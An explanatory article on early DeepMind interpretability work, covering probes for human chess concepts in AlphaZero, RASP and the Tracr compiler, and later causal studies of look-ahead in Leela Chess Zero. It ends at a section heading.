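# DeepMind's early interpretability research: chess concepts in AlphaZero and the Tracr compiler

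## The two projects and the systems they studied

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes internally. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), engineers design how a network learns but do not specify what it learns. Training adjusts a very large number of parameters until the outputs are good, but it does not produce a readable explanation of what the network computes. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, ran two early projects on this problem. In one, researchers looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a system that taught itself chess. The other produced Tracr, a compiler that turns short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models.

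The chess study came first. Its lead authors were Thomas McGrath of DeepMind and Andrei Kapishnikov of Google Brain, then a separate research group within Google. Their co-authors included Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, who assessed AlphaZero's games as an expert. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) appeared as a preprint in November 2021. A shorter journal version with the same title (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) followed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 14 November 2022, with Martin Wattenberg of Harvard and Google as an additional author. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) released *Tracr* as a preprint in January 2023 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. McGrath is the only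 person on both author lists.

McGrath and colleagues investigated whether AlphaZero, which had never seen a human chess game, represents anything like human concepts. Researchers had already found human-like concepts in other networks, such as single neurons in an image classifier that respond to snow or mountain tops. But those networks had learned from human data, and the classifiers' training labels were human categories, so the concepts might have come from the data. Those networks also didn't outperform people, and perhaps only relatively simple systems are easy to interpret. Neither explanation would apply to AlphaZero, which learned without human games and plays better than people. McGrath and colleagues also thought the answer mattered in practice. If a strong network's representations don't resemble human concepts, even a faithful explanation of its decisions may be of little use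 to people, and there is little point in investigating further.

Tracr was motivated by a different problem, which is that interpretations of a network are hard to verify when nobody knows its true mechanism. This problem applies to the chess study as much as to any other work in the field.

### AlphaZero

Earlier chess engines relied on human chess knowledge. Stockfish, the open-source engine that won the 2016 computer championship, evaluates a position by features that its programmers chose, such as material, mobility, king safety and pawn structure. It adds up these features, each multiplied by a weight, and applies this formula across a huge tree of possible continuations. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced the formula with a neural network and gave the system, AlphaZero, no chess knowledge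 except the rules. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported that it won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60 thousand positions a second and Stockfish roughly 60 million, so AlphaZero relied much more on its network's judgement of each position.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns two outputs, each from a small block, or head, at the end of the network. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move. The value head gives a single number for the expected result of the game, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Stockfish's evaluation of a position consists of named terms that a player can inspect. ChessBase, a publisher of chess software and news, wrote in November 2021 that AlphaZero's evaluation, by contrast, comes with no explicitly stated intermediate steps.

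AlphaZero chooses a move by combining the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of moves, favoring those to which the network assigns high probability, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and later simulations use that value when selecting moves. After a set number of simulations (800 per move in the training games of the chess study), the search uses the number of visits to each move to produce a new probability distribution, $\pi$.

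Training uses this search as a teacher. The network starts from random weights, AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, and the rules score the outcome $z$ as −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises a value $v$ that differs from the game's actual result. The second grows when the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ are low for moves that the search favoured, and the third keeps the network's weights from becoming too large. The search looks further ahead than a single pass through the network, so its choices are usually somewhat better. The network improves by learning to predict those choices, and the cycle repeats with a new round of games.

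For the chess study, the team trained AlphaZero from scratch for one million steps, compared with 700,000 in the original work, and repeated the training from different random starting weights. Each step used 4,096 positions from a store of the latest million self-play positions. After every 1,000 steps, the system saved a checkpoint, which is a copy of the network, and began generating games with it. A full run produced about a thousand checkpoints, a more complete record than human chess history offers, and much of the study depends on them. To keep the games varied, the team added random noise to the move probabilities and had AlphaZero sample its moves during the opening phase instead of always playing the move its search visited most. Its opening preferences therefore don't necessarily show which move is best.

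Inside, the network keeps the shape of the board. The input is a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 numbers. Fourteen grids describe each of the last eight positions (twelve for the pieces, two for repetitions), and seven more hold the side to move, castling rights and move counters. The data then pass through 20 layers. Each layer's output has 8×8×256 numbers, which one can picture as a list of 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 activations in all. A layer copies the previous layer's activations forward, adds the result of its own computation, and sets anything negative to zero:

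$$\mathbf{z}^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{z}^{l-1} + g^{l}(\mathbf{z}^{l-1})\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{l}$ stands for the activations after layer $l$, and $g^{l}$ for what that layer computes. The two output heads read only from layer 20.

All of the study's measurements concern this network without the search. McGrath and colleagues worked directly with the policy head's move probabilities, called the prior because the search has not yet revised them. AlphaZero would not necessarily play the move with the highest prior, although training pulls the prior towards the search's choice. The researchers left out the search because, according to the preprint, the network holds the "intuitive" side of AlphaZero's play, while the search does the explicit calculation. This choice is sensible, but it limits the study's claim to one component of a superhuman player, since AlphaZero achieved its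 superhuman results with the network and search together.

### The missing ground truth

An interpretation is a claim about mechanism, for example that a certain layer computes whether the king is in check. Judging whether such a claim is right requires the ground truth, the correct account of how the network arrives at its output. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that the true mechanism is rarely available for a network trained on ordinary data, and that uncovering it is the purpose of interpretability methods.

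When researchers have no known correct explanation to check against, they tend to judge an explanation by whether it looks plausible. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that this reliance on intuition had in some cases already produced "illusory progress". Their two case studies were saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly affected the output, and attempts to assign meanings to single neurons. McGrath and colleagues cite a finding that saliency-type explanations of a trained network and an untrained one were visually indistinguishable, so these explanations can hardly show what the trained network learned. They acknowledged a related weakness in the chess study's own main tool, small models called probes that predict a concept from the network's activations. Probes detect correlation but cannot establish cause.

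One way around the problem is to build in part of the correct explanation. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* does this by inserting words that correlate with the label into text, then checking how highly each explanation method ranks those words. The test is useful, but it establishes only which inputs should matter. A mechanistic explanation must also show how the network gets from those inputs to its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two stronger options. Researchers can force a network during training to follow an explanation they chose in advance, or they can skip training and compile a known program directly into the weights, as Tracr does.

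In November 2026, Barez and colleagues described the standards of interpretability research as still evolving, noted recent calls for its claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and proposed an evaluation framework.

### Transformers and the RASP language

Compiling a program into a transformer requires some correspondence between lines of code and parts of the network. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a language model and single letters in the examples below. An embedding step first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then reads this vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. AlphaZero's layers work in much the same way, but a transformer doesn't clip the sum between layers.

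Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which are small conventional networks. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. For each position, a head assigns weights to the positions in the sequence, takes the weighted average of what it reads there, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. An MLP layer transforms what the stream holds at each position separately. A final step turns the stream into the output.

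The description is simple, but working backwards from trained weights to an algorithm was hard even for small models. Elhage and colleagues studied only transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and said they had had much less success understanding MLPs.

Theorists had long understood recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one token at a time, by analogy with finite state machines. Transformers had no such abstract model, so *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed one in the form of a small programming language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Every value in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input. Two are available from the start: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions counted from zero.

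A program builds new sequences from these in two ways. Elementwise operations change each entry on its own, as in `3*indices`. To combine entries from different positions, the programmer has to use `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares every position with every other and produces a grid of true and false entries, which records the positions that each position picks out. `aggregate` then averages the values of some sequence over the positions picked. A short program on the input "hello" shows all the pieces:

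| RASP expression | Result for "hello" | Counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `indices` | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | contents of the residual stream at the start |
| `3*indices` | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | computation in an MLP layer |
| `before = select(indices, indices, <=)` | each position picks itself and all earlier ones | attention pattern of a head |
| `aggregate(before, 3*indices)` | 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 | average that the head writes back to the stream |

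The last row is a running average. At the third letter, for example, it is 3, the mean of 0, 3 and 6. The order of the steps sets a minimum depth, because the head cannot average `3*indices` until an MLP has computed it and so must be in a later layer.

RASP is deliberately restricted. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so cannot repeat a step an arbitrary number of times. A RASP selector either includes a position or excludes it, whereas a transformer's attention head can spread its attention across positions in any proportions. Programmers can write only algorithms that people know how to specify. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

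The researchers used RASP programs to predict how many layers and heads a transformer would need for a task. They then trained ordinary transformers of those sizes, and most reached at least 99.5 per cent accuracy. But the trained networks did not always use the program's method. For reversing a sequence, the head in the second layer matched the program's `select` pattern, but the head in the first layer did not. The program finds the length of the input by attending evenly to every position, whereas the trained head gave more weight to the last one. For sorting, one layer was enough although the program called for two, apparently because the alphabet was small enough for the network to count how often each letter occurred.

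Even when a correct program for a toy task is known, a transformer trained on that task may not run that program. To ensure that it does, someone has to set the weights directly. Weiss and colleagues' compiler produced only a layout of heads and layers. They called the step to concrete weights, which includes deriving the MLP weights for each elementwise operation, "beyond the scope of this work". Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to do this.

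## Finding human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network

### From a chess idea to a probe

Before anyone can look for a chess idea inside a network, they have to define it precisely enough for a computer to measure. McGrath and colleagues therefore treated a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. One of their simplest examples is the bishop pair, which a player has while they own both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. With $\mathbf{z}^0$ for the network's input, the concept is

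$$c(\mathbf{z}^0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the side to move has a bishop pair} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Other concepts return a range of values, such as the difference between the two sides' pawn counts.

The team took many concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation, including material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and the total score. They chose this old version to allow comparison with an earlier book about AlphaZero's play. They also wrote 116 concepts of their own for more specific features, such as pins, forks (one piece attacking two others) and details of pawn structure.

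The positions came from 100,000 randomly chosen games in ChessBase's archive. After removing duplicates, the team drew 100,000 positions for training the probes and 30,000 each for validation and testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left the rarest concept with 50,363 training positions. The team used the same positions for every checkpoint, whereas positions from AlphaZero's own games would have changed as its play changed.

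For each position, the team recorded the activations $\mathbf{z}^l$ after layer $l$ and trained a probe $g$ to predict the concept from them. For numerical concepts, the probe is a weighted sum, $g(\mathbf{z}^l) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z}^l + b$. For yes-or-no concepts, it converts that sum to a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The team kept the probe simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept from the piece locations, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network.

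Even a weighted sum can overfit when it has thousands of activations to choose from, so the training loss includes a penalty on the weights:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(\mathbf{z}^l_n) - c(\mathbf{z}^0_n)\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b| .$$

The first term is the average squared error over the $N$ training positions. The L1 norm $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Penalising it drives most of the weights to zero, so the probe is sparse and uses only a small share of the activations. The team set the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, separately for each probe using the validation positions.

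They scored numerical concepts on the test positions with the coefficient of determination,

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $c_m$ is the true value for position $m$, $g_m$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

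Repeating this for every layer and many training checkpoints gives a grid of scores for each concept. McGrath and colleagues called the chart of these scores a what-when-where plot because it shows what the probe can predict, when in training this becomes possible, and where in the network.

Every plot includes two baselines, the raw input (layer 0) and a network with random weights (training step 0). As a third baseline, the team trained probes on random labels, and these scored zero everywhere. The baselines matter because the input position fully determines the value of every concept. A layer can't add information, but it can rearrange it so that a weighted sum can pick it up. A score well above the baselines shows that training has led the network to do this.

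### What the plots show

In many of the plots, scores are low for the raw input and the untrained network, and they often stay low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. From then on, scores rise steeply across the first layers and level off, typically past layer 10 of 20. AlphaZero's preferred opening moves changed rapidly around the same stage of training. A second training run produced very similar plots.

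Stockfish's total score is among the most complex concepts because it combines the engine's whole assessment of a position. McGrath and colleagues reported in the preprint that, from 64,000 training steps onwards, a sparse weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations after ten layers accounted for over three quarters of the variation in this handwritten formula ($r^2 > 0.75$). Some agreement is expected because both systems estimate who is winning. The more specific concepts are better evidence that the network's intermediate steps resemble human ones.

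These include whether the side to move is in check and whether it can capture the opposing queen. Scores for both rise gradually over the early layers. This may be because each filter in AlphaZero's network covers only a 3×3 block of squares, so information about a bishop on the far side of the board needs several layers to reach the piece it attacks. Scores for another concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move, keep rising throughout the network. This concept depends on the consequence of a move that the opponent has not yet played.

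By contrast, the scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms peak in an early layer of well-trained networks and then drop. Imbalance adjusts the material count for the mix of pieces each side has. The network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or it may store it later in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. The probes cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a researcher who examined only the last layer would miss this information.

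The probes never did well on some concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop, and their scores on a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Pawn concepts were over-represented among the failures. McGrath and colleagues suspected the sparsity penalty, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a sparse probe can't use information about all of them.

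### Clues in the probe's errors

The team also examined the largest errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. These were the top 0.05 per cent of errors, or about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken.

McGrath and colleagues attributed this to a difference in how the two engines search. Stockfish searches deeper during an exchange of pieces, so its evaluation formula can ignore a capture that the search is about to examine. AlphaZero's simulations may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the coming recapture, which requires a minimal form of look-ahead.

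The explanation is plausible, but it is based on 12 positions, and the team proposed it after seeing them. In its favour, the team said that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they had tried, and that they had not tuned the cutoff. Still, a network could learn that an attacked queen is bad for its owner without representing the position after the capture, and it might likewise recognise the mate threats as patterns.

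### Which concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluation

Reading a concept from the middle of the network doesn't reveal how it relates to the network's output. To study this, the team reversed the direction of prediction. They computed a list of concept values $\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{z}^0)$ for each position and used it to predict the output of the value head:

$$\hat{v}(\mathbf{z}^0) = \tanh\big(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{c}(\mathbf{z}^0) + b\big).$$

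The tanh function keeps the prediction within the value head's range. The team fitted new weights for each checkpoint, so the weights show which concepts best predict AlphaZero's evaluation at each stage of training.

In the first version, the list contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By convention, a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to these values, though nobody had given them to AlphaZero.

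The second version used six Stockfish concepts, scaled so that their weights were comparable. In the journal article, the weights of material and space were the first to differ reliably from zero, at 2,000 steps. Those of king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps and became substantial from 32,000, when the scores for these concepts in the what-when-where plots also rose sharply. Imbalance never mattered much. In the preprint, however, material entered at 16,000 steps and space arrived late. The finding that material comes before king safety and mobility is therefore firmer than the exact timing or the place of space in the order.

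### What a successful probe leaves open

These weights, like the probe scores, are correlations. A probe might succeed because the network represents a different quantity that usually accompanies the concept. Testing the probe on separate positions guards against overfitting, but it doesn't reveal this problem if the two also occur together in those positions.

The usual remedy is to change the concept and see what else changes. This is difficult in chess because concepts depend on one another. McGrath and colleagues gave the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen to safety would remove one concept (the queen can be captured) but create another (the king is in check). They also considered changing the activations directly, but warned that this could put the network into a state it never reaches in normal play and produce meaningless results. They did not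 try either intervention.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. Suppose one set of 64 activations, one per square, marks the squares where an enemy queen can be captured. The network would then represent the concept perfectly, but a sparse probe might use only the squares where captures are most common and so score below 1. The sparsity penalty also affects the baselines. The difference in material became predictable only after training, although each side's piece count was easy to predict from the raw input. The team took this as a sign that the probe could use only a limited part of the input. A low score at layer 0 can therefore partly reflect the penalty.

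Stockfish's threats term combines the threats on the board with a programmer's opinion of how much each is worth. When a probe predicts the term badly, the network may not detect the threats or may weigh them differently. Probes score highly for queen captures and mate threats, which suggests that the network detects at least some threats. As the team acknowledged, no particular $r^2$ marks the point at which a network "has" a concept.

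The location of a concept in these plots may also depend on conditions. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500, with all weights fixed, moved the attention computation behind forks 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer deeper in the eight-layer network. AlphaZero has no rating input, but the result suggests that a location found under one condition may not hold under others.

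### Behavioural tests in Hex

In a parallel study, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues at Brown University examined whether a network of this kind can act on the concepts that probes find. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces. Experienced players know many useful patterns, such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player connects the pieces by filling the other.

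The researchers trained probes for nine such concepts and used a stricter control than random labels. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserves the information but destroys the patterns. They then subtracted each probe's accuracy on the rearranged boards from its accuracy on the real ones. Finally, they built positions in which the agent would win if it used a concept correctly and lose if it didn't.

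By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that help a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. It still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the dead-cell tests, perhaps because a wasted move makes no difference in a game that is already decided.

Lovering and colleagues also found that the agent began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes' accuracy improved, and that it passed them with search before its policy network passed them alone. They concluded that a concept emerges first through search, and that the network learns it later as it learns to predict the search's choices. If the same is true in chess, the rise at 32,000 steps shows when AlphaZero's network learned these concepts, and the full system may have played in accordance with them earlier.

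These tests connect concepts to play, but Lovering and colleagues acknowledged that the tests do not show that the representation found by the probe produces the winning move. They also noted that an agent could pass every connection test with the single general rule of interrupting a chain that is about to win.

### Interventions on Leela Chess Zero

Testing whether a concept found in the network causally affects its output requires access to the network. McGrath and colleagues said that sharing AlphaZero's weights was technically infeasible, so outside researchers have worked with Leela Chess Zero, an open engine that follows AlphaZero's approach. The Leela versions discussed here are transformers that treat each of the 64 squares as a token. They are different networks from the one DeepMind studied, so findings about them may not hold for AlphaZero.

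The first major result came from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). The team collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's policy network solves without search and a weaker version does not. They then used a method called activation patching. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the position so that Leela preferred a different move. They ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. A large change in the output meant that those activations mattered.

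The third move of a solution, counting both sides' moves, is the player's own second move. In layer 10, patching the square where that move would end had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. This was far larger than the effect of patching other squares not directly involved in the first move or the alteration. One attention head often carries information from this square back to the destination of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the single attention weight between these two squares to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 or lower. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

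This is much stronger evidence of look-ahead than the 12 queen captures, because the interventions show that Leela's output depends on information about a later move. Jenner and colleagues noted that they had selected difficult puzzles, followed only one line of play in each, and had not worked out the algorithm.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Information about the seventh move was weak, though still more readable than in a random network, and the results varied greatly with the pattern of squares involved. In puzzles with two roughly equal solutions, patching a later square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, which suggests that the network compares alternatives. Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

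A network may not play the move that its internal look-ahead points to. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (August 2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek passed the activations of each Leela layer through the final policy head to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the last layers replaced it. The team repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and still found signs of look-ahead, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

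To find out what had overridden the solution, Sandmann and colleagues used the Stockfish 8 concepts from McGrath and colleagues' work to measure how the moves favoured at each layer would change king safety and threats. Later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the team shifted the activations to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The preference for safety is thus a cause of many of these failures, although the team did not identify the mechanism behind it. For AlphaZero, this implies that a probe could find the right idea in a middle layer while the network's prior favours another move.

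*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the direct intervention that McGrath and colleagues had considered. The team broke down the computations of a newer Leela network into features that are each active in few situations, and then worked out what the features meant, rather than choosing concepts in advance. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. In a position with a checkmate in one move, the team switched this feature on at the target square, and the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent.

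Before any intervention, the network gave a pawn capture a slightly higher probability than the mate. Lin and colleagues traced this to the network putting too much weight on defence, which fits Sandmann and colleagues' finding. When they suppressed a feature that marked one of the player's own pawns, the probability of the mate rose to 90.6 per cent. Their detailed causal account covers only one position, and they could not interpret some of the features they found.

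## How AlphaZero's play developed, and what people could learn from it

The checkpoints that showed when concepts appeared in the network also show how its choice of moves changed. Nenad Tomašev, who co-wrote the chess study, wanted to know whether chess theory has a natural order of development. He told Peter Doggers for *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that nobody can restart human history to see whether players would discover the same ideas in the same order, but researchers can retrain AlphaZero many times. He called the system a "Petri dish" for this question.

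### First moves in training and in five centuries of games

McGrath and colleagues sampled the human games for the comparison from ChessBase's database. The oldest dates from 1475, and only 135 survive from before 1800. The sample grows to 9,615 games for 1850–1900 and about 10,000 for each decade of the twentieth century. From 1970 onwards, they used games by the highest-rated players. For AlphaZero, they read the prior for White's first move at successive checkpoints in three training runs.

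They measured how widely the choices were spread with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of games, or of the prior, that goes to move $i$. Entropy is zero if every game starts with the same move. It reaches its maximum, $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits, if all 20 legal first moves are equally likely.

AlphaZero started at this maximum because an untrained network gives every first move the same probability. After a million training steps, the three runs had entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, an average of 2.86. Human games from before 1800 have an entropy of only 0.33 bits, since nearly all of them begin with 1.e4, which moves the pawn in front of White's king two squares forward. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy of human play had risen to 1.87 bits, as 1.d4 (the same move with the queen's pawn) and quieter first moves became popular. In terms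 of equally likely moves, AlphaZero narrowed its choice from 20 to about seven, while people widened theirs from little more than one to almost four.

McGrath and colleagues said the reason for this difference was unclear. The human record pools the knowledge of many fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's includes its games as a beginner and follows a single strategy as it changes. Part of the contrast also comes from the starting points, because AlphaZero's entropy began at its maximum and could only fall, while human play before 1800 was already about as narrow as it could be. The final figures are not directly comparable, because random noise in AlphaZero's training games leaves some probability on every first move. The comparison therefore shows that AlphaZero did not retrace human history, but it is weak evidence that AlphaZero found more good first moves than people have.

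### Standard openings in a short window

AlphaZero's prior over opening moves stayed roughly uniform for the first 25,000 training steps, and then 1.e4 and 1.d4 rose quickly. Black has 20 possible replies to 1.e4. The four classical ones (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) together held 20 per cent of the prior at the start, the share expected by chance, and 80 per cent by about 60,000 steps. In the same period, the network took up both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3 for White after 1.e4 e5, then dropped 2.d4 and kept 2.Nf3, which is also the usual human choice. It refined these preferences over the remaining hundreds of thousands of steps.

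McGrath and colleagues proposed that the network had by then learned enough about the value of pieces and about mobility to recognise good openings. The timing fits, since the weight of material in AlphaZero's evaluation grew mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, but the team did not test whether one change caused the other. In the preprint, they ruled out a trivial explanation based on the positions from completely random games that training began with, because the system used these up within 250 steps, long before the openings appeared. The exact onset depends on the training settings, including how often the system updates the network that generates its games.

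The network's preferences also differ from one run to another. The Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and most studied openings, begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. Black's traditional answer is 3...a6, a pawn move that attacks White's bishop. The alternative, 3...Nf6, is the Berlin defence, which players long considered slightly inferior. Doggers notes that it became popular at the top level only after Kramnik used it successfully in his world championship match against Garry Kasparov in 2000. Many experts now regard the two moves as equally good. After a million steps, the prior in four training runs was as follows:

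| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on 3...a6 and two on the other move, each with a strong preference. McGrath and colleagues took the split as support for the view that neither move is clearly better. It is also a reason to be careful about taking chess advice from a single network, since anyone who had seen only the second run might have concluded that AlphaZero had refuted 3...a6. Self-play may help create such strong preferences, because a network that favours one reply plays more games with it and so gets more practice in the resulting positions.

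ChessBase concluded from this result that there is no "unique" good chess player. That seems right for choices between moves of similar strength, but AlphaZero more consistently learned piece values before basic opening knowledge.

### Kramnik's reading of the games

The team could learn little from opening statistics about how well a network plays the rest of the game, so they asked Kramnik to compare four early checkpoints from one training run. They played the checkpoints against each other in three pairings and gave him 100 games from each. He wrote his assessments before he saw the study's other results.

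In the first pairing, the network from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier network had only a crude grasp of material. It misjudged exchanges in complicated positions and lost because it ended up with fewer or weaker pieces.

The network from step 64,000 then beat the 32,000-step network 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. He saw king safety as the main difference between these two. The weaker network underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks. He also found the stronger network somewhat better in every respect.

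At 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. It could accept a piece that the 64,000-step network had sacrificed for an attack, defend accurately, and win with the extra material. Kramnik noticed less difference in endgames and quiet play. The journal article lists 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the match between these two networks, which add up to only 80 games, so the exact score is uncertain.

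Kramnik's order, with material first and king safety later, matches the weights the team had fitted to AlphaZero's evaluation. He had not seen those weights, so the match is independent support. It is not conclusive, because chess teachers introduce the ideas in the same order, and an expert may tend to see a familiar progression.

He also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skill, which wins material or gives checkmate within a few moves, before positional skill, whose benefits appear much later in the game. McGrath and colleagues suggested that search depth could explain this order. Early in training, the prior is spread over many moves, so a search with a fixed budget cannot look far ahead. As the prior narrows, the search goes deeper and can begin to reveal the value of positional moves.

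To test the remark, Kramnik chose ten tactical and ten positional openings, all of which theory considers equal. The checkpoints played 100 games from each opening, and the team converted the results into differences in Elo, chess's rating scale. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123.

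Both differences are in the direction Kramnik expected, but they are small. The first corresponds to scoring 89 per cent of the available points instead of 88, which could easily be chance. The second is harder to interpret because 58 per cent of the positional games were drawn, compared with only 34 per cent of the tactical ones. Among decisive games, the later network did better in the positional openings, winning 91 per cent compared with 81 per cent in the tactical ones. Positional openings may just give the stronger side fewer chances to win. The team called the result circumstantial evidence and left open which of the two skills developed first.

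### Looking for concepts without a list

The probes tested only for concepts that people had listed in advance. Chess is unusually well suited to this approach because programmers have spent decades turning its theory into formulas. Nobody can write a reliable function for a fuzzier idea, such as whether an argument is persuasive, so the method may not extend to the domains where interpretability would be most useful. It also cannot reveal ideas that people don't have. Kramnik told Doggers that some patterns that make little sense to humans seemed to be meaningful to AlphaZero, and that players might be missing something important.

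McGrath and colleagues recognised this limitation and took a first step beyond it with non-negative matrix factorisation, a way of breaking a large table of numbers into a few recurring patterns. For one position, a layer's activations form a table with a row for each of the 64 squares and 256 columns. The method approximates this table as a product,

$$\hat{\mathbf{Z}} \approx \mathbf{\Omega}\,\mathbf{F} .$$

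Each of the 36 rows of $\mathbf{F}$, called a factor, is a pattern across the 256 columns. $\mathbf{\Omega}$ records how strongly each factor is present on each square. Neither matrix may contain negative numbers, so factors cannot cancel each other out. The team fitted the factors for each layer on 10,000 positions, which gave 720 factors over the 20 layers. They displayed the weights in $\mathbf{\Omega}$ on a chessboard.

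Some of these pictures were easy to read. A factor in the first layer marks diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third layer marks the opponent's diagonal moves at full length. This supports the earlier explanation that information about distant pieces needs several layers to cross the board. Another third-layer factor counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square, which would help calculate exchanges. In layer 18, one factor appears to mark good destinations for the player's next move, including the square of an undefended enemy queen.

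Factorisation did not need a list of concepts, but people had to guess what each factor meant, and most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. This may be because the number of factors was wrong, because the activations at a square no longer described that square, or because the factors were too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers. The team said that even a plausible interpretation is not definitive until someone has validated it quantitatively, ideally by changing the input. They published all the factors online, and McGrath told ChessBase that he would be excited to see others work out their meaning.

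### Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero

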